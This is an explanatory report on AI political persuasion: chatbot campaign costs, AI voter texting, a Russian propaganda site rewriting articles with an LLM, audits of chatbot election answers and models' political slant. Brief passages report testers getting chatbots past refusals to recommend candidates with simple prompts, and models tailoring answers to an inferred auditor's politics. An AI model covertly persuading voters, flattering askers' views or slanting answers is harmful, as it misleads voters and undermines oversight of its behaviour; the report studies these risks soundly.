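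Applying the same discount to both probably underestimates chatbots. An advertisement loses much of its effect because people ignore it, while someone who types a reply has at least read something. But the chatbot should lose some of its effect too. Of the 248 people who answered the paid invitation, 59% typed nothing, and many had presumably come for the gift card. The $53 estimate counts people who typed a single statement, whereas the typical participant in the immigration experiment replied four times and wrote about 100 words. The researchers also compared transcripts and found that people from Prolific were more willing to engage than people from Meta. If the chatbot kept half its effect, it would cost $96 to $147 per persuaded voter.

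The 1% figure is also defensible. Field experiments have repeatedly found that campaign messages do very little in general elections, and 12 experts are a small sample whose answers imply anything from under $2 to $100 per persuaded voter. The advertisement's cost per persuaded voter is too uncertain to establish which method is cheaper, but most of the range favours advertising.

The choice of prices also favoured chatbots. In Google's own data, the same YouTube advertisements cost $2.70 to $8.10 per 1,000 views, which would cut the $100 figure to between $5 and $16, even with the 1% discount. The $50 price came from an election season, when campaigns bid against each other, whereas the Meta advertisements ran a few months after the election and cost about $12 to $14 per 1,000 people reached. If the Meta advertisements had also cost $50, the unpaid invitation would have cost about $13 per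 conversation, or $265 per persuaded voter. That figure is only a rough guide because video and ordinary Meta advertisements are different products, but a party recruiting people to a chatbot in October would certainly pay election-season prices.

A "persuaded voter" here is someone who changed their mind about immigration policy, which is worth less to a governing party than a vote. The chatbots that argued for Harris and Trump each shifted stated votes by about 1.3 pp, if the gap between them is split evenly. If that effect faded at the same rate as the effect on preferences, about 0.4 pp would remain after a month. At $2.39 to $3.68 per conversation, each additional stated vote would then cost roughly $540 to $840, or more if the effect is smaller outside the experiment.

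### Newer models and cheaper computing

Chatbots have become more persuasive since that estimate. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested four newer models on 12,988 Americans in August 2025. On tuition for illegal immigrants, the chatbots raised support by 20.3 pp on average, and a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds raised it by 13.5 pp. On the minimum wage, the figures were 13.6 and 5.9 pp, but that comparison is weaker because a technical fault showed participants a blank page instead of the video. The researchers therefore took the video's effect from their 2025 study and adjusted for differences between the two samples.

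These results replace the earlier finding that chatbots and advertisements were equally persuasive, at least under forced exposure. A good part of the improvement could come from the newer chatbots writing more, rather than from better models. In the 2025 immigration experiment, researchers told the chatbot to keep each reply under 60 words, and it wrote a median of 258 words per conversation, compared with 614 for the newer chatbots. In the British contest, holding AI to short, slow replies erased its lead over coached debaters.

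The 2026 study does not repeat the cost estimate, but its results can be used to adjust it. Compared with a chatbot that is only as persuasive as an advertisement, one that is 1.5 times as persuasive cuts the cost per persuaded voter by a third, and one that is 2.3 times as persuasive cuts it by a little over half. Neither reduction comes close to offsetting the cost of a conversation, which is at least 48 times that of an ad view.

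Cheaper computing would help even less. Running the model accounted for about 5 cents of the cost of each conversation, so making it free would cut the cost per persuaded voter by $1. Nearly all the rest of the money goes to recruiting people and getting them to talk. Costs would fall further if the conversations were with people who use a chatbot for their own reasons, because its owner does not have to recruit them. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate of 121 million daily users across six leading chatbots in March 2025, about a thousand times the size of Prolific's American panel, and they expect the risk to grow with that audience.

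*Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the journal version of the 2025 study gives almost the same range, $48 to $75. The published estimate therefore still depends on a few hundred dollars of advertising from early 2025, and no field trial appears to have measured how much a chatbot persuades the people such advertising attracts.

A trial would not be expensive. Researchers could recruit people who click on an advertisement, randomly assign them to a persuasive or a neutral conversation, and question them some weeks later. An 80% chance of detecting a 5 percentage point effect would require about 1,600 people in each group. At $3.68 each, the conversations would cost about $12,000, although finding the participants again might well cost more.

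### How people judge outreach by AI

A campaign that invites millions of people to talk with its chatbot also affects those who decline. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people each in the United States and Britain to consider a campaign contacting them about an issue they found highly important. The researchers randomly varied whether the contact came from a human campaigner or an AI chatbot, and whether its purpose was to inform or to persuade.

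People in both countries found the AI's outreach less acceptable than a human's, less beneficial and more threatening to their freedom to form their own opinions. They were also more inclined to avoid the campaign in future and thought worse of the organisation behind it. Contact that was openly meant to persuade had the same five effects, whether it came from a human or an AI.

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch explain each penalty differently. People who sense that someone wants to change their mind tend to defend their freedom not to change it. With AI, they may feel that a machine doesn't belong in political conversation. A volunteer at the door may believe in the cause and can be held to account for what they say, while a chatbot looks like a tool for getting a result.

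The sixth measure, willingness to take part, showed no AI penalty. People disapproved of the chatbot, but the study gives no consistent evidence that they would refuse to talk to it. An intention to persuade made people less willing to take part in Britain but not in the United States.

All of this evidence comes from people imagining contact with a campaign, and people are poor judges of how they would react to a real message on a busy evening. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch reply that most people will learn about AI campaigning from the news and never talk to a campaign's chatbot, so their opinion of the idea matters in itself.

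A backlash against the invitations could matter a good deal, because many people see an invitation for every person it persuades. The paid invitation on Meta reached 8,253 people, of whom 73 typed at least two statements. If 5% of those 73 changed their minds, it persuaded three or four people. A backlash among one in 2,200 of the others would have cancelled that gain. Those invitations came from a university, and nobody has measured whether one from a political party would cause such a backlash. The cost estimates leave out any backlash.

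### Telling people that the persuader is an AI

Labeling a political chatbot as AI may not make it less persuasive, even if people dislike political AI. In their immigration experiment, Chen and colleagues had the chatbot tell about 1,270 participants that it was an AI and another 1,250 that it was human. Its effect was the same in both groups. Given the margin of error, disclosure could still have reduced the immediate effect by up to about a fifth, and the effect after five weeks by nearly half. Participants who were told it was an AI also wrote slightly more to it, a median of 104 words compared with 92. The researchers cite three other studies from 2025 in which telling people that a message came from AI made little difference.

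However, the chatbot disclosed very little. It gave its name, said it was an AI assistant, and explained that it and the participant had been instructed to discuss their views on tuition. It did not say that it was meant to change the participant's mind, and it had no political sponsor to declare. Hedrih adds that people who meet an AI in a scientific study may assume it is neutral. A chatbot that opened by saying it worked for the governing party would lose that benefit.

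Jungherr and Rauchfleisch expect disclosure to become normal, as American, European and British rules move towards requiring it for political content made with AI. Disclosure may have its main effect before the conversation starts, when people decide whether to reply. Chen and colleagues' experiment could not detect this, because its participants had already agreed to take part. Their Meta advertisements did tell people they would be talking to an AI, and fewer than one conversation began for every 250 accounts that saw the unpaid version. Without a matching advertisement that offered a human to talk to, we cannot tell how many people were put off by the AI and how many did not want to discuss tuition fees.

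## AI persuasion in real elections and influence operations

Campaigns have used conversational AI since at least 2020, and propagandists have used language models since at least 2023, but no field trial has measured how many votes a party's chatbot wins. The results of elections in which these tools were used are a poor substitute for such a trial.

Judging AI advertisements by election results gives opposite answers for the two stages of Ken Paxton's 2026 run for the US Senate in Texas. Paxton won the Republican primary, in which an AI-generated advertisement supporting him showed his rival, Senator John Cornyn, dancing with a Democratic congresswoman. He lost the general election, in which his campaign and its supporters made several deepfake advertisements about the Democrat James Talarico. NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*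 (2026) covers both contests, but the conclusion in its headline is based on the judgement of political strategists, and nobody in the article had measured an effect.

### Why an election result is not enough

The Texas election has no control group, because nobody can rerun it without the advertisements. Without a control group, it is easy to credit AI for a win or blame it for a loss. VentureBeat's *How Mark Kelly used conversational AI to help win a Senate seat* (2020) reports that Kelly's campaign engaged more than 180,000 Arizona voters through Facebook Messenger in one month. But Kelly was also a former astronaut running in a swing state, which could help explain his win, and the number of voters engaged doesn't show how they would have behaved without the chatbot.

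Comparing campaigns that used AI with campaigns that didn't would be a poor test of AI's effect, because candidates who expect to lose have more reason to experiment. The American Prospect's *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* (2025) expected AI to make the biggest difference for challengers in seats that are safe for the incumbent, partly because using it gets them into the headlines. If such candidates adopt AI first, its users will lose more often than other candidates even if it helps them. AI use also differs by party. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, estimates that campaigns and their allies spent at least $187 million on AI-made advertisements in the 2026 midterms. More than 90% of that supported Republicans, many of whom lost, but they might have lost by more without the ads.

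Campaigns also use television advertisements, leaflets and canvassing at the same time, and outsiders rarely know which voter received what. In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025), researchers put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024. The answers are a good record of what the models could have told voters, but they cannot show which voters asked or what they did afterwards.

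An observational study could avoid some of these problems. It would need a log of who talked with the AI and for how long, along with official results or turnout records. Some people would also need to have missed the conversation for a reason unrelated to how they were going to vote. Suppose a party plans to text voters in every precinct of a county, but a fault at the phone company blocks its messages in half of them. The party's share falls from 48% to 47% where the messages arrived and from 48% to 46% where they didn't. The smaller fall suggests that the messages gained the party 1 percentage point. Researchers would still have to check that the party's share had changed by similar amounts in both sets of precincts in earlier elections, and that the fault had not mainly affected one type of precinct, such as rural ones.

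A gain of 1 point is a high estimate, however. If 10% of a precinct's voters answer and the conversation shifts their votes by 1.3 percentage points, roughly what Lin and colleagues found for each chatbot in the United States, the precinct's result moves by 0.13 points. Precinct results vary by more than that for many reasons, so such a study could rule out a huge effect but would probably not detect one of realistic size.

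Randomised experiments remain the better method, and researchers can run them during a live campaign. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) reports a field experiment from the 2024 US elections, though it studied human creators rather than chatbots.

### Two-way texting in the 2026 midterms

In 2023 and 2024, a few campaigns tried using AI to talk to voters by phone. Ashley, a chatbot from Civox, called voters for a Democratic congressional candidate in Pennsylvania (Swenson, 2023, *Congressional candidate’s voter outreach tool is latest AI experiment*). Civox's software later made almost 1,000 calls in five minutes for Matthew Diemer, a Democrat in Ohio. According to DT Next's *The year of the A.I. election that wasn’t*, nearly everyone hung up within seconds of hearing a voice that called itself an AI volunteer.

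By 2026, several companies were selling text messaging instead. Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent* describes one of them, Convos, which sets up an AI agent using the candidate's biography, policies and events, supplied by the campaign. Someone at the campaign usually writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over if the voter answers. Convos advises its clients to open with a sentence, an introduction and a question, and its chief executive promises replies within 30 seconds in any language.

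CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes how Ace Parsi, a Democrat running in heavily Republican West Virginia, used chatbots because he wanted more voters to feel heard. He did so even though he called himself "personally pretty against AI" and had drafted a proposal to restrict new data centres.

The best public figures on the scale of AI campaign texting come from the companies themselves, in KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026). Convos worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and aimed for more than 100 in 2026. By July it had about half that many. Vector Political, a competitor, said it had sent 2.5 million texts that year and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. It said 5% to 10% of people respond, and 10% to 20% of those go on to exchange ten or more texts. At those rates, between 5 and 20 of every 1,000 people a campaign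 contacts exchange that many.

This is a much better response than Chen and colleagues got from their advertisements, where fewer than one person in 100 typed even two statements. The response rate matters because finding willing people accounted for nearly all of the cost of their conversations. But a reply to a campaign text may be rude or only one word long.

The AI in these exchanges may also be less persuasive than the AI in the British experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI lost its lead over coached debaters when it had to write short messages slowly. A texting agent can reply quickly, but long, fact-filled paragraphs are hard to read on a phone, and the companies advise against them. Campaigns also use the agents to collect information. Vector Political partner Marty Santalucia talked about "listening" to voters, and campaigns use what voters say to plan later messages.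 That might help a campaign considerably even if the chatbot changes no one's mind.

None of the companies that KERA News quoted offered a comparison between voters who had talked with an AI and similar voters who had not, and no independent study of the effect on votes appears to have come out since the election. Such a study will be difficult because researchers can't compare places that a campaign texted with places it left alone unless they know which campaigns used the software. Companies selling AI texting say their clients don't want publicity, partly to protect the method from rivals and partly because they are unsure how the public would react. North Dakota and California require campaigns to say in the first message that a voter is talking with a virtual assistant, which may help researchers a little.

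Others in the business are skeptical of AI texting. Jessica Alter of Tech for Campaigns, which helps Democrats with digital marketing, says political texts worked until campaigns sent too many, though she thinks AI texting might still help with turnout. Nathan Rifkin, whose company Scale to Win sells texting services to progressive groups, worries that AI could send false or offensive replies in the candidate's voice.

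Some campaigns also tried to influence the chatbots that voters use. According to Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026), the liberal-leaning group Run for Something built a system that checks what chatbots say about its candidates. For a transit board election near Denver, the chatbots often did not recognise the office. The candidate got himself and his opponents listed on Ballotpedia, an election reference site, to give chatbots a source showing that the race existed.

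Being visible in this way may inform people without winning them over. Macdonald (2026) reports three experiments in which nearly 2,900 unaffiliated voters under 35 discussed their policy priorities with a chatbot. The voters learned a good deal about the parties, but Macdonald found no effect on whether they took up a party, though the chatbot was not trying to persuade them.

There is even less evidence of campaigns using AI to converse with voters outside the United States. Hackenburg and colleagues note that parties in India and Brazil campaign heavily through messaging apps such as WhatsApp. Parties could use AI to persuade voters on these apps, but the heavy campaigning there isn't evidence that they do.

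### A Russian website before and after it adopted AI

Propagandists have even less reason than campaigns to publish their methods, but their mistakes can reveal them. DC Weekly, a website posing as an American news outlet, belonged to a Russian influence operation that the BBC and Clemson University exposed in December 2023. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compared what the site published before and after its operators started using a language model.

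Until September 2023, the operators mostly copied articles from outlets such as The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT, changing little except the name of the source. From 20 September, they had an OpenAI model rewrite articles, largely from Fox News and Russian state media. The researchers could date the change because the wording stopped matching text elsewhere on the internet. Some articles contained stray notes from the model. One named GPT-3 as the generator, and others described the slant the operators wanted, such as cynicism about NATO or a favourable view of Donald Trump. The model also scored possible source articles for importance, presumably to help the operators choose.

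Wack and colleagues collected a nearly complete record of the site before its exposure and analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier period beforehand. A comparison with the two months just before the switch would have overstated the AI's effect, because the operators had cut back during those months.

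Wack and colleagues also ran a regression discontinuity analysis, which fits one trend to the weeks before a cut-off date and another to the weeks after, then measures the jump between them at the cut-off. The jump was statistically significant, but the slowdown just before the switch may have made it larger. The method also assumes that nothing else changed at the cut-off. The operators chose the date, however, and the researchers acknowledge they cannot rule out that the operators also hired staff or received more money at the same time.

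They then asked whether the content became more varied. A statistical model grouped words that tend to occur together into 28 topics and estimated the share of each article that belonged to each topic. For an article with shares p₁ to p₂₈, the entropy is −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, which is zero if the article covers only one topic and rises as it divides more evenly among several. The average entropy was close to 0.28 before the switch, equivalent to an article split 92% to 8% between two topics, and close to 0.46 after it, equivalent to a split of 83% to 17%.

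| Measure (Wack and colleagues) | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average topic entropy of an article | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| Score for "The text mentions guns" | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| Score for "The text mentions crime" | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Score for "This is US domestic news" | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Score for "This is international news" | 0.70 | 0.83 |

The paper calls the rise in entropy almost a doubling, but it is 55%. Entropy is also an odd measure of a site's breadth, since it describes how mixed the average article is. A site that ran 28 articles, each on a different single topic, would have an average entropy of zero. The range of outlets the operators could draw on is better evidence of breadth. It widened because the model could translate Russian articles and give mainstream ones the desired slant.

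The other rows compare June with October 2023, using a second model that scored how strongly an article implied each sentence. Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October, which accounts for some of the change. The figures for guns and crime still rose after the researchers adjusted for mentions of Israel and Ukraine.

To test persuasion, the researchers randomly picked ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and showed them to Americans on a survey panel. The final analysis included 880 people. Participants said how far they agreed with the article's main claim, a measure largely taken from *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*. Articles from both periods substantially raised agreement from before reading. The older articles persuaded slightly more, but the difference was not significant, and readers found the site equally credible whichever period the articles came from.

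This is good evidence that the operators could produce more without an obvious loss of quality. It doesn't prove that the two kinds of article were equally persuasive, because there were only ten articles from each period and the two sets covered different events. Both groups of readers were also paid to read the articles.

The survey does not show how many Americans read the AI articles on the actual site. DC Weekly's greatest known success was a false story that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people, including members of Congress, repeated it on social media. Wack and colleagues describe such stories as carefully crafted inventions and think most of the site's articles served mainly to make it look like a real newspaper. So AI may have helped the yacht story by making the site look respectable, even if none of the 22,889 articles around it persuaded many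 people.

### Output, readers and effects

Other operations have produced plenty of content but reached few readers. Many accounts posted articles by Doppelganger, a Russian propaganda network, but an analyst told CyberScoop that each post drew at most a handful of views. Analysts at the security company Recorded Future thought some of the network's material was probably AI-generated but could not be certain. Chinese operations did somewhat better with images, which Microsoft's analysts said had attracted more engagement from real users. Engagement does not show that users changed their opinions, since people also reply to posts they disagree with.

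Before Moldova's 2025 election, a Russian-funded network hired people to spread pro-Kremlin messages with the help of ChatGPT. *The robots are trying to destroy democracy, but first, a typo*, a post by the blogger endhitz, takes this case from a review by CETaS, a security research centre at Britain's Alan Turing Institute. The post also cites OpenAI's reporting on operators who combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts so that no single part exposes them. This makes the AI's contribution hard to isolate, even for someone who knows the operation exists.

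AI companies' reports on misuse, such as the 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic reports cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), are useful mainly for establishing that an influence operation took place. A company can see what an account asked its model to write, but once the text is on another platform, the company usually cannot tell who read it or whether they believed it. It also sees only the operators who use its products, so its reports leave out those who run an open model on their own computers.

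Hackenburg and colleagues write that influence operations now reportedly use AI to hold two-way conversations with members of the public. When these conversations are covert, they are harder to observe than a fake newspaper. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025) argues that influence operations are shifting from being run by people to being run by AI. It also says that domestic elites and parties are now major sources of online manipulation, alongside foreign states. The domestic sources matter more for entrenchment, because a governing party has a more direct interest in staying in office than a foreign government has in keeping it there.

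### The argument over 2024

Most of those who looked for damage from AI in the 2024 elections found little, though many experts had expected it to disrupt elections around the world. VICE's *Did AI Deepfakes Change the 2024 US Election?* reports that the Alan Turing Institute identified 27 pieces of AI-generated content that went viral during that year's European elections. Most people who saw them already agreed with the message. In the United States, the News Literacy Project collected about 1,000 examples of misinformation about the presidential election, and 6% of them involved generative AI.

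In *'Not the AI election'* (Tuquero, 2024), Paul Barrett of New York University said that generative AI had turned out to be unnecessary for misleading voters, because familiar methods such as false captions worked well enough. AI images of animal abuse spread after Trump claimed that Haitian immigrants in Ohio were eating pets, but the images only illustrated his claim.

This is a strong argument against the fear at the time of a flood of convincing fakes. Readers have limited time and propaganda was never scarce, so making more of it cheaply need not change much. But precautions may partly explain why 2024 was quiet. Sixteen states passed laws on AI in elections that year, and OpenAI barred campaigns from using its services, so 2024 is a poor guide to a year with fewer restrictions.

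The cases were also nearly all images, recordings and posts, which each deliver one message and cannot answer objections. Counts of viral content miss private conversations with chatbots. Messages can also do harm when the audience already agrees, by prompting them to act. In the petition experiments, AI increased signing mainly among people who already supported the cause.

Voters hung up on AI phone calls in 2024, and sceptics can fairly cite this as evidence against conversational persuasion. But it is weak evidence about text messages, which 5% to 10% of people now answer.

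AI advertisements in 2026 mostly repeated the earlier pattern. Many were deliberately absurd, such as one that put Democratic politicians inside a Trojan horse. A voter in Texas told NHPR that he remembered seeing AI advertisements but none of their content. In a University of California San Diego survey, about 61% of Americans were concerned that deepfakes had affected the midterms. Such widespread concern could damage trust in elections, but it does not show how many people the deepfakes persuaded.

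### How many votes might have changed

No published evidence shows that AI persuasion changed the winner of any election. Vector Political, one of the larger known efforts, held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. If each had moved votes by 1.3 percentage points, its clients would have gained roughly 260 to 390 votes in total, or about a third of that if the voting was a month away. David Rand, a senior author of the candidate experiments, says in Free Malaysia Today's *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) that about one American in 25 named a different choice after the conversation. That higher rate would imply 800 to 1,200 changed votes if everyone who switched voted as they said.

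Even the higher number is small when divided among a company's clients, and many of the conversations presumably were not attempts to persuade. The same number would matter more in a contest like the transit board election, where few voters know the candidates and the margin may be a few hundred votes. Voters there might also be easier to persuade, as people were on the Massachusetts ballot measure. However, these figures cover only one company and run only to July.

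That company could have tested its effect on turnout at little extra cost by randomly choosing which of the voters who replied got an agent that encouraged them to vote. With 10,000 to 15,000 voters in each group, it would have had an 80% chance of detecting a rise in turnout of about 2 percentage points using the public registers.

The calculation also covers only conversations that a campaign started. Hundreds of millions of people talk with general-purpose chatbots each week, sometimes about politics, and the records of those conversations belong to the companies that run the chatbots.

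## Everyday chatbots and the political slant of their makers

A campaign that wants voters to talk with its chatbot must first find them, which accounts for nearly all of the cost. The owner of a popular assistant already has an audience. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults for *Americans and AI 2026* and found that about half use chatbots and about a quarter use them every day. These people open the assistant for their own purposes, and many have no reason to expect it to try to persuade them. A slight political slant in its answers would add almost nothing to the owner's costs and could continue for years between elections.

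NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia who spent hours going through his 2026 ballot with ChatGPT. He already used it for meal plans and job hunting. For the ballot, he told it his political principles, including when he votes Republican and when he doesn't. Few campaigns could get that much time from a voter or learn that much about him.

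### How many people ask chatbots about elections

Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026) found that in mid-October 2026, 8% of American adults said they were using chatbots for information about that year's elections, including 11% of those under 50 and 4% of older adults. Of those who used chatbots this way, 76% wanted to know where candidates stood and 40% wanted suggestions on how to vote. That last group is about 3% of all adults, or some 8 million people. By comparison, Vector Political, one of the larger sellers of AI texting, had reported at most 30,000 conversations with voters by July.

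Other surveys give higher figures. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) reports that 15% of registered voters planned to seek political information from chatbots. Infobae's *Casi el 40% de las respuestas de chatbots sobre las elecciones* (2026) reports a National Conference on Citizenship survey in which two in five Americans had looked for election information with AI tools. "AI tools" is broader than "chatbots", and some people may have counted the AI summaries above search results, which six in ten adults read. In the same survey, only 40% trusted AI tools on when, where and how to vote, which is a reason not to assume that people believe whatever an assistant tells them.

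Chatbots are much more likely to recommend a candidate when users share their own views. Asharq Al-Awsat's *36 % من المشاركين استعانوا بالذكاء الاصطناعي لاختيار مرشحي مجلس الشيوخ* describes a Yale experiment in which about 2,500 weekly chatbot users in 35 states could question a chatbot about their Senate race however they liked. Over a third asked for help choosing a candidate. When they did not share their views, only xAI's Grok recommended anyone with any regularity, in 14% of such conversations. When they did, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 79% of conversations and Claude in 40%, with Grok and Google's Gemini in between.

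Princeton CITP's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports a very different result. Just before the vote, 160 people in five states with close Senate races let a browser extension send questions to ChatGPT through their own accounts. Some questions named a priority, such as the cost of living, and asked whom to vote for. ChatGPT explicitly recommended a candidate in 2 of 576 answers. The use of fixed questions probably explains much of the difference, since the Yale participants could explain themselves and press for an answer.

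In NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), reporters found that five chatbots at first declined to recommend anyone, but all except Gemini produced lists of candidates after two or three prompts. Saying that the voter was in a hurry was often enough to get a list.

A list that matches a voter's stated views reflects the voter's preferences and need not change them. But the assistant can still influence the match by choosing which issues to ask about. A voter who is conservative on crime and liberal on health care may get different answers depending on which issue the conversation starts with.

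### Wrong answers about voting

The largest test of chatbots' election answers in 2026 mostly measured accuracy. Innovating for the Public Good's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) covers 151,872 answers from seven products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and two AI features of Google Search. The auditors asked about 63 close races and took their questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions to resemble what voters type.

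In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have led someone to miss a deadline, turn up on the wrong day or skip a required step. On these questions, Claude gave an outdated or inaccurate answer one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten. Across all questions, 5.1% of answers contained a clear factual error.

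Anthropic objected that the auditors had run part of the test through its programming interface (API), which lets software query a model directly, and where some of Claude's election safeguards may not have been active. The auditors replied that they had compared Claude's answers through the API with its answers on the website and found similar results, but NPR describes that comparison as a separate internal study, so outsiders have to take it on trust. The objection affects Claude's score and also the overall rate, since Claude and Copilot produced three quarters of the clear errors, but it doesn't affect ChatGPT's rate of one in ten.

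Error rates also depend heavily on the questions and the scoring. Forum AI, a company that evaluates models, found at least one factual error in almost 40% of eight models' answers about elections. Infobae notes that the published account omitted the number of questions and the scoring method.

Chatbot errors help or hurt a governing party only if they affect one side's voters more than the other's. If a chatbot gives everyone the wrong deadline, both parties lose votes. The audit found that chatbots refused or failed to answer 32% of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. This gap could affect a result wherever Spanish speakers vote differently from their neighbours, even if nobody intended it.

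### Where a slant comes from

A political slant is a consistent lean in a system's answers towards one side of a dispute. It may come from the training data without anyone choosing it, the supplier may choose it, or a government may ask for it. An unplanned slant helps whichever side the training data favoured, but that side cannot count on keeping the advantage. A supplier can choose which side to help and later change its mind. The greatest danger of entrenchment comes from a government that can impose the same slant on every supplier, because dissatisfied users then have no chatbot without that slant to switch to.

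A slant can enter a model at several stages. In its first training, a model picks up opinions common in the text it learns from, so governments can influence it by publishing a great deal. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Propaganda Is Already Influencing Large Language Models*, found large amounts of Chinese state-coordinated media in open Chinese-language training data. When they gave an open model extra training on such material, its answers about China's leaders and institutions became more favourable. Commercial models also described those leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English.

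Post-training can add to a slant or reduce it. In *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) had each model vote 100 times between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. Before post-training, the French model Mixtral chose Biden 47 times and Meta's Llama 3 chose him 85 times. After post-training, both chose him every time. Potter and colleagues could not tell which part of post-training caused the change, and the companies may not have intended it. For example, people who reward a model for sounding considerate may unintentionally reward one party's vocabulary.

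System instructions are text that the supplier places before every conversation, usually hidden from the user. An owner who wanted to change a chatbot's slant quickly would use them, because changing them requires no retraining. Text from the user can have a similar effect. *Political Plasticity* (2026) put politically biased examples into the user's prompt and found that models' answers shifted substantially on economic freedom, but less on personal freedom.

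Many assistants search the web before they answer, so a slant can also come from the pages they find. Campaigns and influence operations write material specifically for chatbots to pick up, according to NPR. In Forum AI's tests of four chatbots in May, 35% of answers on foreign policy cited state-controlled media such as China's Global Times or Russia's RT. These citations show that state media can get into answers without having been in the training data, though they don't prove that the answers took the government's side.

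### Measuring a slant

IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* describes a test in which the research studio Convovo told two models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 races and not to hedge. Grok 4.7 named Republicans in 92% of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol named Democrats in 97%. OpenAI objected that Convovo had used the API, while the consumer version of ChatGPT declined to answer the same question. Tapan Parikh, who led the work, said simple prompts could get past the refusals in both companies' apps and produced largely the same choices.

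A model that always picks the Democrat when forced to choose might still describe both candidates fairly to someone who asks about their tax plans, so Potter and colleagues also asked 18 models about Biden's and Trump's policies on 45 topics, collecting 48,600 answers. The models refused to discuss the negative effects of Biden's policies 35.6% of the time, compared with 16.9% for Trump's. They wrote more about the positive effects of Biden's policies than of Trump's (170 words versus 147) and more about the negative effects of Trump's policies than of Biden's (165 versus 144).

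Unequal answers about two candidates can still be fair, since one candidate's policies may have done more harm. Refusals are better evidence of a slant than differences in length or tone, because there is no good reason for a model to list the drawbacks of one side's policies but refuse to do the same for the other's.

An average over many topics can also hide a slant. A model that sides strongly with Republicans on crime and strongly with Democrats on abortion would score as a moderate. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul and Ibrahim, 2025) compared 43 models with American legislators, judges and voters, and found that the models looked moderate overall because their strongly partisan positions on individual topics cancelled out.

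Models also adjust their answers to whoever seems to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) gave six models the same survey questions with and without hints about the person asking. When the hints suggested a conservative, the share of answers closer to Democrats' views fell by 28 to 62 percentage points. Hints that the person was a progressive Democrat moved the answers only about an eighth as far. One interpretation is that models already respond to a political questionnaire without hints as if a left-leaning academic had sent it. If so, part of the left-wing slant in earlier studies may have come from models adjusting their answers to suit the researchers.

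The Princeton study avoided some of these problems by using people's own accounts. The extension asked each question twice with ChatGPT's memory of past conversations switched on and twice with it off, and two AI models scored each answer from −3 (favours Democrats) to +3 (favours Republicans). The repeats were needed because ChatGPT's answers to the same question vary. With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. Switching memory on moved the answer at least one point towards the user's party in 19% of cases and at least one point away from it in 14%, so most of the variation was noise.

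| Measure in users' own ChatGPT accounts (Princeton CITP) | Before the election | A week after |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit recommendations in answers to requests for voting advice | 2 of 576 | 34 of 616 |
| Shift towards the user's party with memory on, standard deviations | 0.10 | 0.08 (could be chance) |
| Average distance of answers from neutral, points | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Answers rated roughly neutral | 30% | 36% |

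Chatbots that give Democrats slightly more Democratic answers and Republicans slightly more Republican ones do not obviously help anyone stay in power. This slant may harden opinions, but it does not change the balance between the parties.

A lean in the same direction for everyone would matter more, and the study provides tentative evidence of one. In Princeton CITP's *ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026), the judges scored ChatGPT's answers to a repeated set of news questions at about −0.9 on average, towards the Democrats. But the judges were models from Anthropic and OpenAI. If they lean too, that would largely cancel out when they compare answers with and without memory, but it would bias the −0.9 average. The news questions also concerned events such as a Trump rally, and a plain account of a rally may favour one side.

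Another approach is to ask the public. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025), in *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, had about 10,000 Americans judge answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Democrats and Republicans saw nearly all the models as leaning left. However, the participants were looking for slant and had answers to compare, which made slant easier to notice than it is for someone who asks one assistant one question.

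### What a slanted assistant does to its users

In most experiments on AI persuasion, researchers openly or secretly tell the chatbot to argue for a side. Fewer studies have tested what happens when people only want information or help with a task.

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, randomly gave 299 Democrats and Republicans a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5. Nobody told them the chatbot might be biased. In one task, participants asked it about obscure subjects such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end, and 81% began by asking what the subject was. Compared with the neutral version, the conservative version more than doubled the odds that a Democrat's opinion of a conservative idea would become more favourable. It also roughly quadrupled the odds that members of both parties would shift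 in a conservative direction on liberal ideas.

The liberal version did not detectably outperform the neutral version on the liberal ideas, because the neutral version also moved people in a liberal direction. Even a neutral control can shift opinions. If people have no opinion of a wildlife law and a chatbot explains its purpose, many will like the law.

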